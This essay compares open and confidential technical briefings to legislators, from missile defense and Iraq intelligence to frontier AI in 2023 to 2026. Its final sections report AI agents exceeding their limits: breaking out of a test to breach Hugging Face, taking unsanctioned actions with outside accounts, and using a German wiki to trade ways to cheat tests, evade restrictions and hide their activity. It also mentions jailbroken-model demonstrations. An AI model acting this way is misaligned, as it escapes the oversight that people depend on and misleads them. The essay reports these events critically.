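Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, after three years of argument over two technologies. The president's scientists had given advice on both, but most legislators could not read it. A lawsuit, requests from members of Congress and the scientists' own testimony eventually made much of that advice public, so we can compare it with what officials told Congress at the time. The records are patchier for encryption in the 1990s, Iraq's aluminum tubes in 2002 and the video app TikTok in 2024, but they allow similar comparisons.

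### Missile defense, 1969 to 1970

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists who advised the White House in confidence. The scientists thought the technology for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles was inadequate, and both Eisenhower and Kennedy declined to deploy antiballistic missiles. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, recalled in The Harvard Crimson that these early battles with the military took place "completely in camera".

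Presidents therefore heard the scientists' case in detail, while Congress heard little of it. In 1966 the Senate added $167.9 million for missile defense that the administration had not requested. Defense Department leaks suggested that the Soviet Union was building a second, larger missile-defense system, but it turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), a book by two physicists on how governments use scientific advice, describes how this pressure led President Johnson to approve a limited system in 1967. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced it, he cited seven eminent scientists who opposed a heavier system but did not mention that six of them also opposed the limited one.

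In March 1969 President Nixon turned Johnson's plan into Safeguard, which would mainly protect American missile silos. The Senate Armed Services Committee had called no opposing witnesses in its 1968 hearings, so the Foreign Relations Committee set up a subcommittee under Senator Albert Gore Sr. to hear the other side. Several former presidential advisers testified in open session that even Chinese missiles could get through. Officials replied that other scientists supported the plan, and the senators checked by inviting those scientists.

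- Defense Secretary Melvin Laird supplied a list of eight outside scientists. The subcommittee invited four. One declined, explaining that his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". The other three supported deployment but did not try to rebut the technical objections.
- Laird's deputy, David Packard, said he had talked to the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who had no connection with the Pentagon. Panofsky appeared two days later. He testified that the two had met by accident at an airport, that they had talked for about half an hour, and that he thought the decision to deploy was unwise.
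- In 1970 the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told senators that a committee containing many opponents of Safeguard had reported that the equipment would do the job. Two of its members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Gore that the report took no such position, and then testified against Safeguard.

The Pentagon released the committee's report the following month. The committee had concluded that engineers could design a more cost-effective defense for the silos, and its members had disagreed about whether Safeguard would protect the population from a Chinese attack.

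The hearings corrected senators' picture of what experts thought, a factual question that witnesses could settle in minutes. The witnesses could not settle how well Safeguard would work in a war, and nobody ever found out, because the Army finished only one site and shut it in 1976. Better information did not decide the vote either. The Senate approved the first two sites in 1969 when Vice President Agnew broke a tie.

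### The supersonic airliner, 1969 to 1971

The government was also paying Boeing to develop a supersonic transport, an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Nixon ordered two reviews of the project when he took office in 1969. Primack and von Hippel report in the book's chapter *The Supersonic Transport* that both were unfavorable. A panel of officials found that a very high percentage of people would consider the plane's sonic booms intolerable. A panel of outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the development contracts. Nixon went ahead anyway, and the administration kept both reviews from the public for as long as it could.

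The project's director, William Magruder, then testified to Congress in August 1970 that there was no evidence the aircraft was likely to cause significant adverse effects on the environment. He said this was the considered opinion of the scientists who had advised the government. Von Hippel and Primack (1972), writing in *Science*, compared his testimony with the officials' panel report, which contradicted it on both sonic booms and airport noise.

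Garwin could not give Congress his secret report, but he could testify in hearings. There he explained that the aircraft's takeoff noise, at 125 decibels on a scale of perceived noise, would match 50 jumbo jets taking off together, each at the 108 decibels permitted for ordinary jets. Fifty equal sources are 10 × log₁₀(50), or 17, decibels louder than one, so an aide could check the comparison with a slide rule.

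Officials who had privately opposed the project were less forthcoming. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, had written in March 1969 that the aircraft was neither commercially attractive nor accepted by the public. A year later, Senator William Proxmire asked the reviewers whether they had changed their minds, and only DuBridge had. He now shared the president's faith that American industry would solve the problems. He told one congressman, "I am a soldier." DuBridge behaved much like the reactor builder in the theory of two audiences, who is honest in private but not in public. Garwin was frank in public because he did not work full-time for the administration.

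Public information could also mislead. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported on sonic-boom damage in 1968, and *The New York Times* covered the report under a headline that called the damage very small. The panel had meant that a single boom was unlikely to damage a particular building. Primack and von Hippel worked out what that could mean for the whole country, assuming that 400 aircraft each flew 10,000 miles a day at supersonic speed over land with 60 people per square mile, and that each left a strip of noise 50 miles wide.

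400 × 10,000 × 50 × 60 = 12 billion

So people would hear a boom 12 billion times a day, or about 4.4 trillion times a year. Government tests over cities had led to damage payments of $222 to $600 for every million times a person heard a boom, depending on how analysts counted the population. At that rate, the annual bill would have been about $1 billion to $2.6 billion. Legislators who read only the headline could have thought the total damage was trivial.

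Releasing documents did not change votes immediately. Representative Henry Reuss had obtained the officials' review before Congress voted on the project's 1969 funding, which still passed easily. Over the next year, environmental groups, economists and independent scientists turned the aircraft into a national issue. The House approved the money by only 176 to 172 in 1970, the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41 that December, and both houses agreed to end the project four months later. Some senators had probably learned more about the aircraft, while others faced election opponents who attacked them for supporting it.

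The critics were only partly right. The officials' panel had doubted that the rival Anglo-French Concorde would be viable, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service. But Russell Train, the only important administration official to testify against the project, warned mainly that water vapor from the exhaust would warm the Earth's surface and damage the ozone layer. By 1974 researchers thought the water vapor was perhaps less serious than he had feared and the exhaust's nitrogen oxides possibly much more serious.

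### Whether confidential advisers should speak out

Primack and von Hippel studied other disputes, including those over pesticides and nuclear reactor safety. They found that in every case officials had ignored or publicly misrepresented much of the most important technical advice. They also concluded that public information and scientists' public activities had influenced the outcomes more than confidential advice had.

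Von Hippel and Primack write that advisers usually keep quiet because they doubt that speaking out will work and fear losing their inside influence. Primack and von Hippel argue that this influence shrinks anyway as a poorly informed Congress becomes less able to hold the administration to account. Garwin handled the conflict between advising privately and speaking out by acting like a lawyer with several clients. He would advise both Congress and the president, but would not use one client's information when advising the other. He drew his testimony against the airliner from public sources.

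The best argument for confidentiality came from Judge Malcolm Wilkey in *Soucie v. David* (1971), the D.C. Circuit case over Garwin's report. He wrote that officials need private advice from subordinates, who may be less frank if they expect disclosure. The court's majority accepted that the law protected advice and recommendations, but held that it generally did not protect facts unless they were inseparable from policy deliberations. Under that rule, Congress could have had Garwin's noise figures without his recommendation. The government released the report only after Congress had ended the project, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971) records.

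Primack and von Hippel wanted more scientists to join public disputes, and they chose cases that had already become national debates. They acknowledged they could have listed an equal number of cases in which public protest by scientists achieved little. They also accepted that a few charges of bias or irresponsibility against independent scientists were justified. In 1971 the Operations Research Society of America accused several of Safeguard's critics of faulty testimony, but von Hippel and Primack thought the charge rested on one narrow technical issue. Other experts could debate the charge because both it and the testimony were public.

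### Encryption, 1993 to 1996

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave copies of the keys with the government, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Officials argued that without this access, criminals and foreign enemies could hide their communications.

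Legislators heard the dispute over encryption export controls in both open and closed settings. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* reports that when Representative Maria Cantwell tried to relax the controls, the House Intelligence Committee deleted her proposal after heavy lobbying by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Software companies could not rebut anything the agency said to members in confidence.

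A Senate subcommittee held an open hearing on Clipper on 3 May 1994. According to the civil liberties group EFF, the witnesses included officials, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie and Stephen Walker, the president of a computer security company. The NSA's director, McConnell (1994), testified that the system would improve privacy because most people used no encryption. Critics in the room could dispute that, but the chair, Leahy (1994), announced that McConnell would have to limit his public remarks for national security reasons and that senators would then move to a classified session, which critics could not attend.

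Levy's *Slouching towards crypto* describes a classified congressional briefing in 1995 at which the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, and the NSA's William Crowell explained how hard it is to break encryption with long keys. Freeh complained that the government lacked the technology to do it. Closed briefings are supposed to elicit candid admissions of weakness like this one, but it also supported the officials' case for access to keys, so they had reason to make it in public too.

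Officials seem to have been less open about where the policy might lead. The administration presented Clipper as voluntary, but *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, a collection by the privacy group EPIC, includes documents in which the FBI advocated a domestic ban on encryption without government-held keys. A senator who assumed in 1994 that the scheme would stay voluntary was missing an important fact about the FBI's thinking.

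In late 1993 Congress commissioned an independent study from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. Senators asked whether the Clipper program could wait for the results. The NSA answered in its *Written Questions for VADM McConnell* that the program could not wait until 1996.

*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) came from a 16-member National Research Council committee that included a retired NSA official, a co-inventor of modern public-key encryption, and people who were suspicious of government. Thirteen members had security clearances and received classified briefings. The preface describes the committee's role as asking the questions that worried outsiders would have asked if they could. The cleared members agreed that the secret details mattered for particular operations but not much for broad policy. For instance, they learned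 which nations' activities fell into which categories, but the argument depended only on some nations being friendly and others not. The committee published no classified annex.

Officials often defend secret policies with some version of "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". The committee answered that the agencies had every reason to show its cleared members their best evidence, and that those members had seen it and were not persuaded that the public debate lacked anything essential. This is the unravelling argument applied to secret evidence. The committee admitted that it could not be certain an agency had held nothing back, but members with long experience of classified work had heard nothing inconsistent with what they knew.

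Secrecy still has legitimate uses. After the press reported in 1986 that American intelligence had deciphered Libyan messages about a bombing in Berlin, Libya changed its codes. Bobby Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, had argued in 1982 that the reasons for protecting information are often even more sensitive than the information. The committee's method allows for such secrecy, because people with clearances can test secret evidence and publish their conclusion without the evidence.

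The National Research Council also predicted that widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run, and judged that the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. Private use did become widespread. By the end of the decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, there was broad agreement that encryption was essential to the growth of electronic commerce. Freeh's side was right that strong encryption would sometimes keep investigators out. It is harder to measure how much crime encryption has enabled or prevented, so neither side can fairly claim that events have settled the whole dispute.

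### Iraq's aluminum tubes, 2002

The New York Times later reported that American intelligence agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were parts for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which had the government's best nuclear experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were for ordinary artillery rockets.

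In October 2002, days before Congress voted to authorize war with Iraq, members received a classified National Intelligence Estimate, which set out the intelligence agencies' joint judgments and included dissents. The government also published an unclassified white paper. An article reprinted by the Global Policy Forum compares the two. The estimate included the Energy Department's judgment that Iraq's aluminum tubes "probably are not part of" its nuclear program. The white paper weakened this dissent, saying that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges while "some" thought they were for conventional weapons, and it did not name the department.

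Knowing which agency dissented could have greatly changed a legislator's estimate. Suppose a member begins at 50 percent and hears that four agencies think the tubes are for centrifuges and two do not. If each agency is right 60 percent of the time and all judge independently, each opinion shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. The two dissents cancel two of the four favorable opinions, which leaves odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. Now suppose the member learns that one dissenter is the Energy Department, and that it is right about centrifuges 90 percent of the time. Its dissent divides the odds by 9 instead of 1.5, so they fall to 0.375 to 1, or 27 percent. The tubes were for rockets, so the 69 percent estimate would have a Brier score of 0.48 and the 27 percent estimate a score of 0.07, where lower is better. Real agencies do not judge independently, which is another reason to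 care more about which agencies dissent than about how many do.

Editors also removed expressions of uncertainty, such as "we judge" and "we assess", from the public version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Officials told Senate staff that they made the change "purely for stylistic reasons", because the white paper would represent the whole government and "we" no longer fitted. Whatever the motive, readers lost a sign that they were reading opinions. The edit resembles the decline of "think" in the Federal Reserve's transcripts.

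The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated after the war and published a 511-page report in July 2004. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the committee concluded that the information available before the war had indicated the tubes were for rockets, as the dissenters had argued. The committee's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) compared the estimate with what investigators found in Iraq and again supported the view of the two dissenting departments.

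The classified estimate was better than the public document but still flawed. The 2004 investigation found that most of its main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by," the underlying intelligence, as PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reported. The agencies' majority view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program was wrong. Still, a careful reader of the classified estimate had enough information to doubt the claims about the tubes, while the public document provided much less.

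The estimate was about 90 pages long, and congressional aides who guarded the copies later told reporters that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. In the estimate, the full text of the dissent appeared about sixty pages after the first mention of it.

### TikTok, 2024

Members of Congress had worried for years that the Chinese government could use TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. In March 2023 the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a five-hour public hearing. According to the R Street Institute's *TikTok’s CEO testifies unpersuasively at Energy and Commerce hearing*, the only witness was TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, opened by severely attacking the company. She later said, in *Chair Rodgers Opening Statement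 at Full Committee Business Meeting*, that the hearing had "further confirmed our greatest fears".

On 7 March 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee met in secret with officials from the Justice Department, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to Axios (2024). It then voted 50 to 0 for a bill to force ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. Roll Call's *House panel votes for TikTok divestiture, curtailed data brokering* (2024) attributes the committee's speed to the classified briefing. But the committee's own timeline, *TikTok on the Clock*, shows that it had announced the voting session on 5 March, two days before the briefing. Most members had probably made up their minds already, and the briefing may have settled doubts more than it changed conclusions.

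Members outside the committee also received a classified briefing before the full House voted the next week. Fortune (2024) quoted Representative Robert Garcia, who said the briefing had not changed his opinion "at all", and Representative Sara Jacobs, who said officials had described nothing unique to TikTok. The bill passed by 352 votes to 65.

These reactions do not prove that the officials gave a poor briefing, or that Garcia and Jacobs misunderstood it. Jacobs was comparing TikTok with American platforms, and someone could believe every fact in the briefing and still think that it applied equally to those platforms. Another member could agree with Jacobs about the facts and still vote for the bill, because an American company does not answer to the Chinese government. If officials had given members the probability that the Chinese government would obtain Americans' data through TikTok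 within five years, and the probability that it would obtain the same data from other sources, members could at least have seen where they disagreed.

Outsiders still cannot judge the classified evidence. In July 2024 the committee voted to give the transcript of its classified session to the Justice Department, which was defending the new law in court. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Rodgers said members had heard from the intelligence community about the dangers of apps controlled by foreign adversaries. The committee had no plans to publish the transcript, according to PYMNTS's *House Committee Votes to Aid Defense of TikTok Ban*, although officials had also prepared an unclassified document for the session. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law based on the public record, not the classified evidence.

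The law also makes the officials' prediction harder to check. If a sale prevents the harm they predicted, it will be hard to tell whether the members who expected that harm were right. Claims about what had already happened by March 2024 would be much easier to check, and the transcript, if it is eventually released, would show how many of those the officials made.

### Dissent, rebuttal and reading

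| Dispute | Did dissent reach legislators? | Could outsiders reply? | Did members have the documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defense | Yes, once Gore's subcommittee invited critics | Yes, to open testimony | The scientists' report came out after Foster had cited it |
| Supersonic airliner | Yes, mostly from independent scientists | Yes | One review in 1969; Garwin's only after the final vote |
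| Encryption | Yes, in the open hearing | Only to what officials said in public | A full unclassified study in 1996 |
| Aluminum tubes | Yes, in the classified estimate | Only to a weaker public version | Yes, but few read beyond the summary |
| TikTok | Unclear | No | The transcript remains secret |

Officials in these disputes often told legislators what other people believed. McNamara, Foster and Magruder all cited scientists who disagreed with them, and the white paper referred to the Energy Department only as "some". Legislators could correct errors about experts' views without understanding rockets or aircraft engines, just by hearing from the experts themselves. Panofsky corrected Packard in two days, but the public waited nearly two years for the Senate's account of the tubes.

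Openness helped when it let a knowledgeable person answer. It did little when a committee invited only supporters, as the Armed Services Committee did in 1968, or when officials left the most important disagreement out of a document they published. Secrecy did the most damage when everyone in the room wanted the same conclusion. The National Research Council's members with security clearances guarded against this because some distrusted the agencies briefing them and all had time to study the evidence.

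Time may be the least appreciated difference. The encryption committee met for 23 days. Members of Congress had about ten days, with many other demands on them, between receiving the Iraq estimate and voting. The Energy and Commerce Committee voted on TikTok the same day as its briefing. A dissent on page 80 is useful only if a member or a cleared aide has time to read that far.

### Why famous cases mislead

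These disputes have the same selection problem as the BSE inquiry. We know about them because something went wrong, or because someone angry about a decision went to court or to the press. Primack and von Hippel's cases came from national controversies, and the Senate examined the Iraq estimate because investigators found no weapons.

The resulting list can make one format look worse than it is. Suppose private briefings on national security and public hearings mislead legislators equally often, but reporters and inquiries expose half of the misleading briefings and only a tenth of the misleading hearings, because hearings seem too ordinary to be news. The briefings would then appear to mislead five times as often. The list could just as easily be biased against hearings, since a false claim made in private may never become public.

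Confidential advice has also had successes that few people remember. For a decade, science advisers privately persuaded two presidents not to buy a missile defense that the advisers thought would fail. Presidents are a different audience from Congress, and these two had chosen their advisers, but the example is evidence against a simple rule that private advice misinforms.

A fairer sample would include briefings whether or not a scandal followed. An archivist with a security clearance could take every classified technology briefing that one committee received in a given year, extract the claims that can be checked, and judge their accuracy after 20 years. The archivist could do the same for the committee's public hearings that year. The TikTok transcript already exists and could be one of the first entries.

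## How legislators have been briefed on frontier AI since 2023

Since 2023, AI companies, their critics and independent researchers have briefed legislators in formats ranging from classified sessions to televised hearings. The technology has moved so fast that outsiders can already check some of the briefers' claims. The clearest test came in September 2026, when Reuters reported the kind of incident that 29 members of the US House had asked OpenAI about in writing 25 days earlier.

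### Open testimony and closed forums

In public testimony to senators in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to regulate AI and proposed a federal agency to license and audit models, particularly those whose abilities could pose significant risks (Fortune, 2025). When he testified again in May 2025, he had changed his mind about regulation, and senators hardly challenged him on it.

Both of Altman's appearances are on the record, so anyone can compare them. If he had given the same advice in private, a senator who missed the earlier meeting might not have known that it had changed. But the public record is useful only if somebody brings it up. Altman may have had good reasons for changing his advice, and a senator who asked him for the evidence behind the change would probably have learned more than from either position alone.

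The Senate was also meeting experts behind closed doors. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, ran the Senate AI Working Group with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. In the summer of 2023 the group organized three educational briefings for senators, and it said the last of these was the Senate's first classified briefing for all senators devoted only to AI. In September it began a series of private meetings called the AI Insight Forums, and the first guests included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

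Fortune (2023) reported that two senators criticized the first forum. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, objected to treating guests he called "the biggest monopolists in the world" as a source of wisdom on regulating their own products. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, criticized holding the forum in private and complained that senators were sitting there without asking questions. Schumer answered that the subject was highly technical and senators needed to hear from experts.

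Hawley's objection would apply equally to a public hearing with the same guests. Schumer gave a reason for inviting experts but not for excluding reporters. Privacy makes it easier to ask basic questions, but if Warren was right that senators asked none, closing the forum removed outside scrutiny with little benefit.

Later forums dealt with part of this problem. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Schumer's office, contains what participants submitted to the eighth forum, which was on the risks of AI. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks; Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is more pessimistic still; and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. This is close to the panel of opposed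 experts that theory recommends. Outsiders can check the statements, much as they can check the published research from a Family Impact Seminar, but they can't tell whether Casado answered Bengio or which of them the senators found more convincing.

### One hundred and forty briefings in Britain

In Britain, a campaign group called ControlAI has been briefing legislators in private since late 2024. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at practically everything. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. She met parliamentarians in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14. The audience was 42 percent members of the House of Commons and 35 percent members of the House of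 Lords, with most of the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

ControlAI judges the campaign by how many parliamentarians sign a statement. Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also assert that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. García Martínez regards a signature as a verifiable signal that a legislator understands and cares about the issue.

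By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, according to an assessment that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. The assessment also found that about 48.5 percent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. It discloses that its writers belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI.

A signature is good evidence that a legislator is willing to take a public position, but little evidence that their view of the risk is accurate. The statement's opening sentence is a verifiable fact about what prominent people have said. The sentence about security is a prediction with no probability or date, and the rest is a policy request. Legislators could sign whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent or 95 percent.

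Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and two MPs start at 1 percent. After a briefing, one moves to 10 percent and decides that this doesn't justify signing a public statement. The other moves to 90 percent and signs. Their expected Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.09 and 0.73, so the campaign's only signature comes from the MP with the much less accurate estimate. If the true chance were 90 percent, the signer would have the better estimate, but the campaign would still have one signature.

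Signatures also spread without new evidence. García Martínez reports that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, and that after 40 to 50 the campaign began to spread by itself, because supporters introduced colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted taking part. Coalitions grow this way, but later signatures may reflect the influence of earlier signatories more than evidence about AI.

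The briefings probably corrected some factual mistakes. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users, no engineer programmed it to do so. García Martínez also quotes an American campaigner who met at least five congressional offices that did not know existing whistleblower laws leave out AI developers. A briefer could easily test whether legislators know facts like these before and after a meeting. But García Martínez also treats it as settled that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, which experts dispute. A legislator who hears this claim in the same half hour as the facts may not notice that it is disputed.

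ControlAI's supporters can reply that companies get far more access. The assessment lgonza co-wrote counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for technology, it counts 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice. The comparison is loose because companies concentrated on ministers and ControlAI on backbenchers, and MPs don't have to disclose their meetings. Still, neither side had to answer the other in front of the people it briefed, so legislators lost most of the benefit of hearing from rivals.

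### A roundtable and three closed sessions, spring 2026

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee met with AI executives, academics and people using AI in large companies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes the discussion. Members raised federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornographic images, the war with Iran, energy use, and whether an AI system's moral reasoning might stop soldiers from using lethal force. One asked how districts could attract AI firms. With so many subjects, panelists can't have said much about any of them.

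In the sharpest exchange, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, then called for serious federal funding of safety research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". The two remarks are compatible, but Crane would have learned more by asking Atkinson to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which he could have put at one in ten or one in a million.

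The House Homeland Security Committee preferred closed sessions. That month OpenAI and Anthropic gave its staff separate classified briefings on their new cybersecurity models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic had held back its Mythos Preview model from public release because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages. Both companies were working to give federal agencies access to the models.

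The companies' incentives here differ from those of the AI company in the theory of two audiences, which wanted legislators to think its model was weak. A company that hopes agencies will use its model wants both customers and legislators to believe the model is powerful. It would say so in public or in private whether or not it was true, so legislators learn very little from its word alone and need evidence they can check.

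In the same week as the classified briefings, committee members attended a demonstration of "jailbroken" models, which people have manipulated into ignoring their built-in safety rules. The presenters showed how someone could use these models to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary". Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said most of what was shown was available off the shelf, and that this "increases the probability that the wrong person gets it".

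Anyone could test Ogles's factual claim about availability. The increase in probability is harder to judge, because a demonstration shows only that something can happen. To estimate the danger, members would also need to know how often the method works and how much it adds to what an attacker could already find with a search engine.

It also matters whether the presenters or the members pick the example, though the two sessions would look almost identical and probably feel equally alarming. Suppose members think it equally likely that a jailbreak works on 95 percent of requests or on 5 percent. If the presenters show a success they found earlier, members would see the same thing in either case, so they should still give the higher rate a 50 percent chance. If a member makes up a request on the spot and the jailbreak works, that result is 19 times as likely under the higher rate, so the member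 should now give that rate a 95 percent chance.

On 13 May Anthropic gave the committee a live demonstration of Mythos in a closed briefing. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reports that several key members missed it, including Ogles; Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat; and Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's top Democrat. Ramirez's staff were to give her a summary, though a summary would not let her ask follow-up questions.

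An attendee told CyberScoop that members focused on keeping America's lead in AI and also asked which agencies were using Mythos. An aide concluded that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced US models. That may be right, but it also suited Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Defense Department. The department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Neither source mentioned anyone asking whether Mythos would stay within the limits its operators set.

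### Ability and behaviour

Two months later, during a security test, OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The breach supports the general claim that frontier models can find and exploit security flaws by themselves, although it involved OpenAI's models, not Mythos. But a legislator could have understood accurately what the models could do and still not have expected them to do it uninvited.

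On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face breach, had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. Neither was necessary for the test. House members described the disclosure in a letter to Altman published by Rep. Casar's office (2026). A briefing about models' abilities can leave out this kind of information without including any false statements. The press accounts of the spring briefings also include no success rates, so outsiders can't compare what the companies said about their models' abilities with the institute's test results.

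Semafor described Altman's trip to meet senators on 29 July as part of an effort to brief policymakers on his company's latest model while the administration finished a voluntary review process for such models. The breach was not the main subject of the meetings. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had invited both Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*).

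Altman told reporters that he and the lawmakers had discussed OpenAI's new model and what would keep America excited about AI. Legislators had good reason that week to want a meeting about an accident instead. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* reports that he wanted the government to be able to test models with new levels of capability, but that he did not commit to making such tests mandatory.

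Two days later, Ogles and Ramirez, who had both missed the Mythos demonstration, asked OpenAI for a briefing on the breach. Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), raised the company's apparent failure to detect its models' actions as they happened.

### What OpenAI told Congress about the German website

On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported another incident. OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, and used it as a message board. The agents swapped ways to cheat on tests, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging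 Face breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents begin using the German site |
| June | The site's moderator starts deleting the agents' pages |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| 29 July | Altman meets senators in Washington |
| 10 August | 29 House members ask OpenAI about other incidents |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies |
| 4 September | Reuters reports the German incident |

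Question 13 of the 10 August letter asked how many times in the past year an agent had acted outside its authorized boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to any government body, affected party or the public. Question 18 asked about other incidents in which agents had affected other companies in similar ways, such as by breaching internal systems.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), OpenAI's reply described automated shutdown systems under development, closer monitoring and tighter limits on internet access during tests. According to a follow-up letter from Casar (2026), the reply mentioned earlier incidents only in a footnote, which referred to "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly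 used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that Representative Pat Ryan, who signed the first letter, later wrote that OpenAI had refused to answer when asked about similar cases.

OpenAI did not tell the 29 members who had asked in writing, and there is no public sign that it told any other legislator before 4 September. It could have told someone like Warner confidentially. A 9 September letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) still included questions about when the company had learned that its agents were using other sites and why it had not disclosed this.

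Whether the July meetings also left senators with an incomplete picture depends on when OpenAI learned of the activity. The researchers who discovered it saw it stop abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and they inferred that the company knew by June. If so, OpenAI had information in July that the senators lacked. If OpenAI learned of it only in August, the July meetings could not have covered it, though the 31 August reply probably still left senators with an incomplete picture. OpenAI confirmed the incident without giving a date.

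OpenAI's defence is that the two incidents were different in kind. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, and the wiki as an example of misalignment (a system not following human intentions) similar to others it had already shared. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and conceded that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand".

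Editing a dormant wiki that accepts edits from anyone is not the same as breaking into a company's servers, and it arguably falls outside Question 18. It is much harder to argue that it falls outside Question 13, which covered any action beyond an agent's authorized boundary, whatever the company called it. If legislators had asked only about "similar breaches", the company could have given a literally true "no".

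Rep. Greg Casar made the same complaint about Anthropic. His office said the company's reply did not address whether it had reported any such events to a government body, an affected party or the public, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

Legislators should still have learned something from the footnote. By the unravelling argument, a company that is known to hold a test result but won't publish it probably has a bad one. OpenAI had acknowledged earlier activities but declined to count them, so members had reason to think it more likely that something embarrassing had happened. Casar seems to have read the footnote that way, since his letter of 2 September, two days before the Reuters report, listed the missing count first among the unanswered questions.

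Within days of a July meeting, other outside websites that OpenAI's agents had misused came to light. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that six research groups found at least ten more. A senator who had left the meeting 90 percent sure that OpenAI had already disclosed every such case would have a Brier score of 0.81 on that statement.

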